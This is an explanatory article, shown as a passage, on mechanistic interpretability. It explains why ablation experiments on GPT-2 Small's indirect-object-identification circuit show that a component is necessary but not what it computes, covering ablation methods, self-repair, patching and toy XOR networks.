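# Showing That a Network Component Is Necessary Versus Explaining What It Computes

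## Network components, tasks and the difference between where and what

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a trained neural network's weights and intermediate values to learn how it computes its outputs. In ablation, one of its most common experiments, a researcher replaces the output of a component (any part of the network that one can alter separately) with a value that lacks the usual information, then measures how much a score on some task drops. If the score drops, the component is necessary for the task, at least under that ablation method, score and set of prompts. The experiment does not establish what the component computes.

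In a much-studied case, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, identifies a circuit (a set of components that together carry out a task) of 26 attention heads. With the model's other heads ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's score of 3.56. When they ablated four more heads, this time inside the circuit, the score fell to 0.24, which is close to no preference between Mary and John. The four heads clearly matter, but Wang and colleagues write that "we do not have a complete answer" about what exactly these heads pass along to the rest of the model.

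### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The values it computes from a particular prompt are its activations, and ablation changes these but not the weights.

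Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and each layer reads from the stream and adds something back, first through its attention heads and then through a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). With h for the stream after a given layer, the update is:

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The additive form is what makes ablation easy to carry out: a component's contribution is one term in a sum, and a researcher can swap that term for another. Later components then read the altered sum, however,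 and their own outputs may change in response. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation precedes each read. Analysts usually fold it into the neighbouring weights.)

An MLP works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a first matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the activations of its neurons.

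Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 of them, and researchers number them by layer and head, counting from zero, so that 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. A head does two jobs with two separate sets of weights. For the position t at which it writes, its output is:

output(t) = Σₛ A(t,s) · W_OV · x(s)

Here x(s) is the stream at position s, and the sum runs over t and the positions before it. The attention weights A(t,s) are positive and add up to one. They come from the QK (query–key) matrix, which scores how well a query formed at t matches a key formed at s. QK therefore determines where the head attends, meaning which tokens get large weights. The OV (output–value) matrix determines what the head writes, given the content at those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable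 from what it moves. In the Mary-and-John circuit, for example, heads 9.9 and 10.7 both attend to names that have already appeared, but 9.9 raises the model's score for the attended name and 10.7 lowers it. Ablating a head's output removes what QK and OV produce together, so the researcher can't tell from a change in the task score which of the two mattered.

### Logits, logit difference and KL divergence

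At the last position, the model multiplies the final stream by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

For a task with one right answer and one obvious wrong one, the usual score is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [ p(Mary) / p(John) ]

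A logit difference of 3.56 means that Mary is about 35 times as probable as John, because e^3.56 ≈ 35. At 0.24 the ratio is about 1.3. Zero means the two names are equally probable, and a negative value means John is more probable. Any change that raises or lowers both logits equally cancels out, so the measure is useful for studying how the model chooses between the two names but can miss other effects of an ablation.

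KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. If π is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and π′ the distribution after ablation, then:

D(π‖π′) = Σᵢ πᵢ · ln(πᵢ / π′ᵢ)

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, chose KL divergence to judge their account of a single head, partly because a value of zero has a plain meaning: the two distributions are identical. An ablation can change the distribution, giving a KL divergence above zero, while leaving the logit difference unchanged. Suppose the intact model gives Mary 49%, John 1% and all other tokens together 50%, and an ablation changes these figures to 24.5%, 0.5% and 75%. Mary is still 49 times as probable as John, so the logit difference stays at 3.89 and the ablation looks harmless. The KL divergence, with the other tokens counted as a single outcome, is about 0.14. However, KL divergence is never negative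 and does not by itself show whether an ablation made the model better or worse at the task.

### Indirect object identification and its 2022 circuit

Wang and colleagues called their task indirect object identification, or IOI. In the example, Mary is the indirect object and John, who appears twice, is the subject. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, using names from a list of 100 and both orders of the two names. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model's mean logit difference was 3.56, it ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, and it gave the indirect object a mean probability of 49%. With a different set-up, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI. In practice, a task is a set of prompts and a metric, so a claim that some component is necessary "for IOI" depends on the choice of both.

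The task was also chosen partly because it has an obvious solution, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The proposed circuit follows this outline. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and others to the word just after it. Both groups produce a signal that indicates that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. Four heads at the final "to" read that signal and pass it into the queries of a later group, which attends to "Mary" more than to "John" and copies "Mary" to the output.

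Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the logits. At each step they copied activations from prompts with unrelated names into chosen paths through the model and looked for a drop in the logit difference. They tried to explain what the heads were doing only after finding them, and they got much further with some classes of head than with others.

| Class of head | Members | Account in Wang and colleagues | Function or label? |
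|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to a name and copy it to the output | Function, with direct tests |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the next position | Function; attention also checked on random tokens |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend to an earlier copy of the current token and write its position | Function, partly tested |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend to the token after the earlier copy; mark where that copy stood | Function known from other work, but a new use here |
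| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Reduce the Name Movers' attention to the subject | Label for an effect, with a partial account of the signal |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the names they attend to | Behaviour described, purpose a guess |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the Name Movers are ablated | Label for an effect |

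The evidence is strongest for the Name Movers. The more a Name Mover attends to a name, the more its output favours that name (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also passed each name token through a head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that token, and checked whether the same name was among the top five logits. For Name Movers it was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

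At the other extreme, a head counts as a Backup Name Mover because of its effect on the logits after the Name Movers are ablated, and the researchers describe their 2% cut-off for that effect as arbitrary. In the intact model the eight heads behave in several different ways, so the class does not correspond to a single computation. Four resemble Name Movers, while one mostly attends to the first "John" and writes in favour of that name.

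The four heads of the opening case, the S-Inhibition heads, fall in between. They are named for their effect on the Name Movers, which paid more attention to the first "John" when Wang and colleagues disrupted what these heads send them. Follow-up experiments separated two signals in the heads' output, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. Reversing the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. This is progress towards identifying the heads' function, but it leaves open how they encode the position and why they attend where they do. For the Negative Name Movers, Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads hedge against confident mistakes, and McDougall and colleagues later proposed a function for one of them, head 10.7.

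The circuit includes no MLPs, but ablating the first MLP layer alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. That layer is therefore as necessary as anything in the table. The 2022 study left its role to future work.

Researchers still use this case. A survey chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the study the standard for tracing a circuit by hand. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, released a library of thirteen algorithms for finding circuits automatically, seven of which they had so far validated only on IOI in GPT-2. The case is useful because researchers can check their results against a published answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the circuit as an outside test because the roles of the heads were settled before that work began. Researchers have also moved the task to newer models, including versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B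 in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ran it on GPT-2 Small and five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, so the case is better evidence about methods than about how large models work.

### Where, what and how

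The IOI study answers three questions, some more fully than others. The first is where the responsible part is, which for the Name Movers means heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The second is what function the part computes, meaning what it takes in, what it works out from that, and what it passes on. An answer to this is a functional claim, such as "these heads copy whichever name they attend to". The third is how the weights compute the function. The OV test on the Name Movers bears on this, since it shows that the matrix turns a name into a vote for the same name. Wang and colleagues say they had no time to run the equivalent checks on the Duplicate Token heads, which would test whether QK detects that two tokens are the same and whether OV copies position.

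An explanation can easily identify the right components but get their function wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, that describes the S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit as identifying the subject's name and suppressing its logit at the final position. Wang and colleagues claim instead that these heads change where the Name Mover heads attend, which in turn lowers the name's logit. Ablating the four S-Inhibition heads would lower the score on either account, so telling the accounts apart requires examining what happens between those heads and the output.

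The word "mechanism" tends to blur the difference between where a network performs a task and what it computes there. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to causal modelling, where a mechanism is a function that turns causes into effects. By that standard, a researcher who knows only which heads matter has located a mechanism but not yet described it. They also note that much current work uses "mechanistic" for any study of a model's internals, which may be why work that only locates the important components is so often called mechanistic.

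Cognitive science has a similar, older scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the computational level (what problem a system solves), the algorithmic level (the representations and steps it uses) and the implementation level (how these are physically realised). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models and puts circuits and activation patching, the copying of activations from one run into another, at the implementation level. On that reading, "where" and "how" are implementation questions and a functional claim belongs to the algorithmic level. Marr's "what" is broader than the "what" of a single component because his computational level concerns the whole task, here naming the person who is not the subject. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*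 (2025) argues that earlier analysts disagreed about networks trained on modular addition partly because they compared them at different levels, and that circuits which look different can share a more abstract solution.

### Two orders of work

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, sort interpretability methods by whether they ask "where" or "what" first. In the "where-then-what" order, a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour and then interprets its parts. The researcher tests the circuit by measuring how closely its outputs match the model's. Circuit error, for example, is the share of inputs on which the outputs differ, so a circuit that matches the model on 940 of 1,000 prompts has an error of 0.06. KL divergence can also be used. Neither measure depends on interpreting the parts, so a project can score well at the first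 stage and stop there.

The "what-then-where" order begins with a candidate algorithm. For IOI, a researcher might posit a variable "position of the first John" and search the network for activations that match it, meaning that changing them has the same effect on the output as changing the variable in the algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between finding roles for given components and finding components for given roles. It lists description and validation as separate steps in finding roles for given components, so an interpretation is a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

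Wang and colleagues mostly worked from where to what, although they had chosen a task whose algorithm they could already outline, and that outline probably helped them recognise the heads they found. Ablation suits this order, but the usual risk is that researchers locate components without fully explaining what they compute. Working from what to where makes the functional claim explicit from the start, but it requires a good guess, because the search can only find an algorithm that someone has proposed. Méloux and colleagues point out that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to try. They also found, in small networks, that neither order guarantees a unique explanation.

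## How to run an ablation and read the result

A researcher who locates a component before explaining what it computes usually starts with an ablation. The researcher chooses the component to remove, the prompts, the score, the value that replaces the component's output, and the random components that serve as a baseline. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven circuit studies and found that no two had used the same method, and that small changes in method can make the same circuit look very good or very poor.

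### Component, prompts and score

The simplest ablation replaces a component's output for every later component. An edge ablation replaces it for only one chosen later component and leaves the original value in place for the rest of the network. Either kind can cover every token position or only some. Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim, so a circuit described as a set of connections at particular positions needs edge ablations at those positions. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit this way but tested it by ablating whole heads.

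The prompts determine what information the task needs. Researchers usually pair each clean prompt with a corrupted one that has the same form but differs in the detail that settles the answer. For IOI, the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so the prompt has no right answer. The mix of clean prompts also matters, because the IOI circuit scores consistently higher on prompts that name the subject first than on prompts that name the indirect object first, and an average over both orders hides the difference.

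A researcher also has to choose how to average scores across prompts. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and an ablated model has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the ablated model keeps 100% of the score. But averaging the percentages for each prompt (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method for the IOI circuit, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages with the second. They also found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the intact logit difference there was close to zero. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still fail on many individual prompts.

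The score can also be the activation of a component inside the model. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit included a feature (a direction in activation space) that responds to successive items, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller changed the score from the logit difference to the activation of this feature and repeated the search. The new circuit included a chain of detectors leading to the feature, first for single numbers, then for number sequences, and then for increasing sequences. The original search had excluded all of these detectors because their effects on the output were below its threshold.

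### The replacement value

Let c(x) be the component's output on prompt x. The main options are as follows.

| Ablation | Replaces c(x) with | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Can the model do the task if the component writes nothing? | Zero may be far from any value the component normally takes, and later components may then behave abnormally |
| Mean | The average of c over a set of prompts | Does the task need the part of the output that varies across these prompts? | The average keeps whatever the prompts have in common, and may be a value that no prompt produces |
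| Resample | c(x′), for another prompt x′ drawn at random | Does the task need the output to match this particular prompt? | The new value carries information about x′ and can push the model towards a particular wrong answer |
| Counterfactual | c(π(x)), where π(x) is x with the relevant detail changed | Does the task need this detail from the component? | π(x) shares the rest of x, so useful information may survive; somebody also has to design π for each task |
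| Optimal | The constant a* that does the least damage | How well could the model do with no information about x from this component? | The search may find a constant that helps with the task, so the result is a best case |

Suppose a head writes 4 when the answer is Mary and 6 when it is John, and the two answers are equally common. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with 5 every time, which removes the difference between the names but keeps the common level. Zero ablation removes both. If later components need a value of about 5 to produce any name, zero ablation will break the task for a reason unrelated to choosing between Mary and John. Resampling keeps the output within its normal range, but gives about half of the Mary prompts the value for John.

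Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement does damage. In deletion, the model loses information that it needed. In spoofing, the new value adds misleading information, so that later components treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion shows that the task needed the component. Optimal ablation is their attempt to isolate it. With M(x; a) for the model's output on x when the component's value is a, and L for a loss that compares this with the intact output M(x), the constant is:

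a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ]

In practice they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. They also prove that no method whose replacement value is independent of the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. Any such method draws its value from some distribution, so its expected damage is an average of the damage done by different constants, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best one.

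The choice of ablation method changes both the measured damage and the ranking of components. For the median head or MLP on IOI, optimal ablation did 11.1% of the damage that zero ablation did, 17.7% of the damage from resample ablation and 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the rest, including almost nine-tenths of the zero-ablation effect, to spoofing. Counterfactual ablation avoids much of the spoofing but needs a hand-made partner for every prompt. Its ranking of the components had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, about 0.83 with those from mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 with that from zero ablation.

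Some of the extra damage may still be relevant, depending on how one defines the task. If the task includes working out that a name comes next, a constant signal for "name" is part of the mechanism, but optimal ablation can supply that signal in place of the ablated component. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for a circuit that should include this step, and mean ablation for one that only has to pick the right name.

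### The random baseline

Removing almost anything from a network may do some harm, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating every necessity and sufficiency test on random sets of components of the same size. In an experiment on the IOI task in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), interfering with eight random heads lowered the logit difference by 0.27, with a spread of 0.37 either way. With variation that large, a researcher needs many random sets, and should report where the chosen component's effect falls among theirs. Matching the sets on size is the minimum, and a stricter control would match other properties too.

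### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Barez and colleagues give formulas that turn these measurements into fractions of the intact model's performance. For a set of components S:

necessity(S) = 1 − (mean score with S ablated) / (mean score of the intact model)

sufficiency(S) = (mean score with everything except S ablated) / (mean score of the intact model)

The IOI circuit's 87% is a sufficiency score of 0.87. Necessity and sufficiency scores can both fall outside the range from 0 to 1. GPT-2 Small's first MLP layer has a necessity above 1, because ablating it reverses the sign of the logit difference. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M, on a closely related measure of sufficiency. A sufficiency score that far above 1 is a warning sign, because the isolated circuit matches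 the model about as badly as one with a very low score. For example, the circuit may leave out components that weaken the model's preference.

The formulas also require a score of zero to mean no ability, which is reasonable for a logit difference but wrong for accuracy. If a model is 90% accurate on a two-way choice and an ablation reduces it to guessing, the formula gives 1 − 50/90 = 0.44, although the ability is gone. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies first gives the right answer, 1.

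Activation patching provides a second way to test both properties. Copying a component's activation from a corrupted run into a clean one ("noising") tests necessity. Copying it from a clean run into a corrupted one ("denoising") tests sufficiency, and the usual score is:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

With a clean score of 3, a corrupted score of −1 and a patched score of 2, recovery is 3/4. Ablating everything outside a circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than denoising the circuit. Denoising lets the circuit's output travel through connections that are not part of the circuit, while ablation blocks those routes and so tests whether the circuit can do the task alone.

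### How much the method changes the verdict

Miller and colleagues re-tested three published circuits. For IOI, they kept the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified but ablated edges rather than heads outside the circuit. The median score rose from around the original 87% to well over 100%. This is awkward because ablating edges at those positions is the test that best fits Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when every position was ablated than when only the specified ones were. The score also rose steadily with the number of corrupted prompts used to compute the mean. Across all variants, some scores were above 100% and others below zero.

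Another of the circuits, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. A model with no relevant information should be right about 33% of the time, and accuracy was roughly that when Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model. With resampling, accuracy was 0% for both the fully ablated model and the isolated circuit, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport and so pushed the model towards a wrong answer. This shows how strong spoofing can be, but it does not refute the original study, which set out to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim a complete circuit.

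The third circuit completes the documentation of Python functions in a small attention-only model. Its edge-level score was much higher with mean ablation than with resampling. Restricting it to the positions its discoverers had listed lowered its scores, which suggests that important computation also happens at other positions in the prompt.

The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a known program, so the algorithm is known in advance. One program computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in this network carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection appears unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it and the network fails. An earlier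 study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms based on resampling against an answer key based on zero ablation, and reported imperfect results. When Miller and colleagues rebuilt the key with resampling and made all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered it perfectly.

### Why necessity and sufficiency come apart

Even with the best method, a component can be sufficient without being necessary. In the simplest case, an OR gate, two heads each output 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one, and the answer is 1 if at least one head outputs 1.

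| Run | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Clean, head 1 ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, head 2 ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, head 1 patched in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, head 2 patched in | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each head has a necessity of 0 and a recovery of 1. Ablating both heads breaks the task completely, but a researcher who ablates them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the answer required a sum of 2 instead, the gate would be an AND. Ablating either head would then break the task, and patching one head into the corrupted run would restore nothing. Mueller therefore recommends running both kinds of test and keeping a component if either shows an effect.

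One can also measure the redundancy directly. Let D₁ and D₂ be the damage from ablating each head alone, and D₁₂ the damage from ablating both:

interaction = D₁₂ − D₁ − D₂

This is 1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate, and 0 for heads whose effects simply add up. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the sets get larger.

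It isn't clear how often real models contain a pure OR gate, where several components are active at once and any one of them would be enough. Mueller (2024) knew of no confirmed case in a large language model. When components have the same effect, their contributions usually add, so each still has some measurable effect of its own. But partial redundancy is common, and it can make the effect of a single ablation misleadingly small.

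### When patching and ablation disagree

Real components write graded amounts rather than 0 or 1. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves what the two methods measure in this case, under some simplifying assumptions. Component i writes in a fixed direction with strength αᵢ(x) on prompt x, and each unit of strength changes the final score by βᵢ. With s₀(x) for everything else in the network, the score is:

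s(x) = s₀(x) + Σᵢ βᵢ · αᵢ(x)

The sign of the score determines the answer. Take a prompt A with a positive score and a prompt B with a negative one. The theorem gives the change in B's score from each intervention on component i:

patching i from A into B: βᵢ · (αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))

ablating i in B: −βᵢ · αᵢ(B)

Patching depends on the contrast between the two prompts, while ablation depends only on the component's level on B. Neither number limits the other, so a large patching effect does not imply a large ablation effect, or the reverse. They are equal when the component writes nothing on A, because patching is then the same as zero ablation. (The formula is for zero ablation. By the same algebra, mean ablation changes the score by −βᵢ times the difference between αᵢ(B) and the average strength.)

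Khemais constructs a family of cases where the two tests give opposite results. Suppose there are three components, each with β = 1, a strength of 1 on A and a strength of −0.5 on B, and let s₀ be 0.5 on both prompts. The score is 3.5 on A and −1 on B. Patching any one component into B adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer. Ablating any one component adds only 0.5, so the score is −0.5 and the answer stays the same. Ablating all three raises the score to 0.5, which changes the answer. Patching any one component is therefore sufficient to change the answer on B, even though no single component is necessary for the original answer.

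To see whether this happens in trained networks, Khemais used small four-layer transformers that look up values in a list of key-value pairs. A marker in each prompt indicates whether the next token is the key itself or a scrambled version, which the network has to unscramble first. In one network, Khemais searched by patching and found a single sufficient component, the output of the first MLP layer. Patching it gave a median recovery of 1.043 over 20 new pairs of prompts and changed the model's top answer in 85% of tests. With the same component ablated by editing the weights, the network still answered 57% of the scrambled prompts correctly. The theorem allows this kind of disagreement between patching and ablation, though this example is only one component in one network.

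Adding a component to an ablation can change the kind of error, not just its size. On 93% of the relevant prompts, ablating a single head made another network unscramble keys that were not scrambled. Ablating the same head together with the MLP in its layer caused the opposite error, and the network used scrambled keys without unscrambling them 97.7% of the time.

The theorem assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged. This is often false in a transformer, because an MLP's input includes the output of the heads in its own layer. Khemais measured the size of this interaction for 39 sets of ablated components in five networks. The larger the interaction, the less often the theory correctly predicted the ablated network's answers (rank correlation −0.83). A cut-off that had cleanly separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 sets failed on the remaining 25,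 and Khemais withdrew it. A second task, with a smaller network, gave a similar correlation of −0.90 over 15 sets. The formulas are a good guide to why patching and ablation disagree, but they don't give a threshold for when to trust either.

### False negatives from self-repair

In self-repair, later components change what they do in response to the ablation, whereas in the OR gate and Khemais's example the remaining components go on as before. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated an attention layer in a language model, later layers partly made up for the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. The Backup Name Mover heads in the IOI circuit are the best-known case of self-repair.

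Gong and colleagues measured how much the backups mask the effect of ablating the Name Movers. With their prompts, GPT-2 Small's mean logit difference was 2.57. Ablating the three Name Movers lowered it only to 2.29, so the heads that write the answer had a necessity of 0.11. The same ablation raised the eight backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

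A rise in the backups' output doesn't prove that they are responsible for the repair, so Gong and colleagues also ran a freezing test. They ablated the Name Movers again, but this time held the backups at the values they had in the intact model, so that they could not respond. For a component u and an ablated set S:

repair by u = (score with S ablated) − (score with S ablated and u frozen)

Freezing the backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, to about 1.72, and raised the Name Movers' necessity to 0.33. The lower necessity value, measured with the backups free to respond, is the right one for predicting how the model will behave after someone removes the heads. The higher value is a better estimate of what the heads contribute while the model is intact, although freezing has the drawback of combining activations that would not normally occur together.

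Finding unknown backups is harder, because a head that does nothing until another is removed looks like an irrelevant head in the intact model. The figure of 0.11 suggests that ordinary ablation can come close to missing both the main component and the backup, whereas Mueller expected it to miss only the backup. Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. In the OR gate, ablating head 2 has an effect of 0 when head 1 is present and 1 when head 1 is removed, so the growth is 1. For the IOI backups, this ranking placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for the damage they did and their depth in the network, did not reveal the backups.

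Self-repair has more than one cause. One is layer normalisation, which rescales the remaining components' outputs when a component is removed. This explains little of the IOI case, since the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth when Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed. Another is copy suppression, in which a head that normally lowers a name's logit lowers it less once earlier heads stop raising it.

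The evidence outside IOI is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with the freezing test in twelve further cases, all in GPT-2 Small. The two agreed better than chance in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. They also tried the method on eight other models, from six families, using induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. In all eight, adding the heads the method selected made the circuit's response to ablation more like the full model's than adding random heads did. In five, the selected heads also did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads, which is a harder comparison. The method requires the researcher to name the main components first, so it can't help when self-repair has hidden those as well. Denoising or a freezing test is then a better place to start. A small drop after a single ablation is weak evidence that a component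 is unimportant until a researcher has tried at least one of these.

### Reporting a necessity result

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an ablation supports a claim about how a particular edit changes a particular score over a particular set of prompts. A report of necessity should therefore state all three, along with the random baseline and whether later components were free to respond. It should not name a function for the component. With invented numbers, and X and Y standing for two heads, such a report might read:

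> The ablation replaces the outputs of heads X and Y in GPT-2 Small at the final token with their means over 1,000 three-name prompts. On 1,000 IOI prompts (15 templates, both name orders), it lowers the mean logit difference from 3.5 to 2.1 (necessity 0.40, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.43) when later heads are free to respond, and to 1.2 (necessity 0.66) when they are frozen at their intact values. Across 200 random pairs of heads from the same layers, the same ablation with later heads free to respond lowers the difference by 0.1 on average and 0.5 at most.

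## Why one ablation result fits several functions

The sample report above does not state what heads X and Y compute, and adding more prompts or using a stricter baseline would not show it. A researcher can measure the effect of an ablation without any idea of what the component computes, so the measurement alone is not enough to choose between two accounts of its function.

### The effect as a formula

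Let f(x) be the value that the component computes on prompt x. Let g be the rest of the model, which receives this value along with the prompt and produces an output. If m is the score of that output and c is the replacement value, the effect of the ablation is:

effect = E[ m(g(f(x), x)) ] − E[ m(g(c, x)) ]

E is an average over prompts. The first term is the intact model's score, which the researcher gets by running the model. The second term contains little or no information about f, depending on the type of ablation.

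| Ablation | c | What remains of f in the second term |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | The average of f(x) | A single average |
| Resample | f(x′), for a random prompt x′ | How often f takes each value, but not on which prompts |

Resampling retains the most, but it breaks the link between prompts and values that defines f. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes the same quantity with the sign reversed, as F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o), where o is the part under study, õ its replacement and F the measured behaviour. This formula also has no term that describes o's function. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) states that ablation measures how important components are and does not aim to explain the causal relationships between them.

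Results on individual prompts narrow down a component's function more than the single-number effect does, but they still fit many functions. Suppose a researcher zero-ablates a component and records the network's output on every prompt, before and after. Take any other function f′ that is nonzero wherever the output changed. There is always a matching g′ that, for each prompt x, gives the original output when it receives f′(x) and the ablated output when it receives 0. Together, f′ and g′ reproduce both runs on every prompt. The results therefore rule out only functions that are zero on some prompt where the output changed. A researcher who also examines the weights can rule out many more, because g′ has to be the rest of the actual network, but the weights are evidence beyond the ablation.

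Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that changing a component affects the behaviour, but the same effect can fit several accounts of what the component does. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of accounts an equivalence class, a term they borrow from statistics for a group of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. In their example, one of two iron filings is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up will not reveal which one it is, but a magnet will. Similarly, more ablations of the same kind will not tell the accounts apart.

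### Two networks that compute XOR

XOR (exclusive or) takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two small networks can compute it in different ways. Each has two neurons, h1 and h2, and its output y counts as 1 when it is at least 0.5. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

Network A: h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2

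Network B: h1 = ReLU(a − b), h2 = ReLU(b − a), y = h1 + h2

| a | b | XOR | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: y | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network A counts the ones and then corrects the count when there are two. Its h2 is an AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Network B separately detects the two cases where the answer should be 1, and its h1 computes "a and not b".

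Suppose a researcher ablates A's h2 or B's h1. Each is 1 on one of the four inputs, so mean ablation replaces it with 0.25. Resampling from the four inputs replaces it with 0 three-quarters of the time and with 1 otherwise. The next table gives y and the network's answer for each replacement value.

| a | b | XOR | A, h2 = 0 | A, h2 = 0.25 | A, h2 = 1 | B, h1 = 0 | B, h1 = 0.25 | B, h1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
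| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 | −2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | −1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
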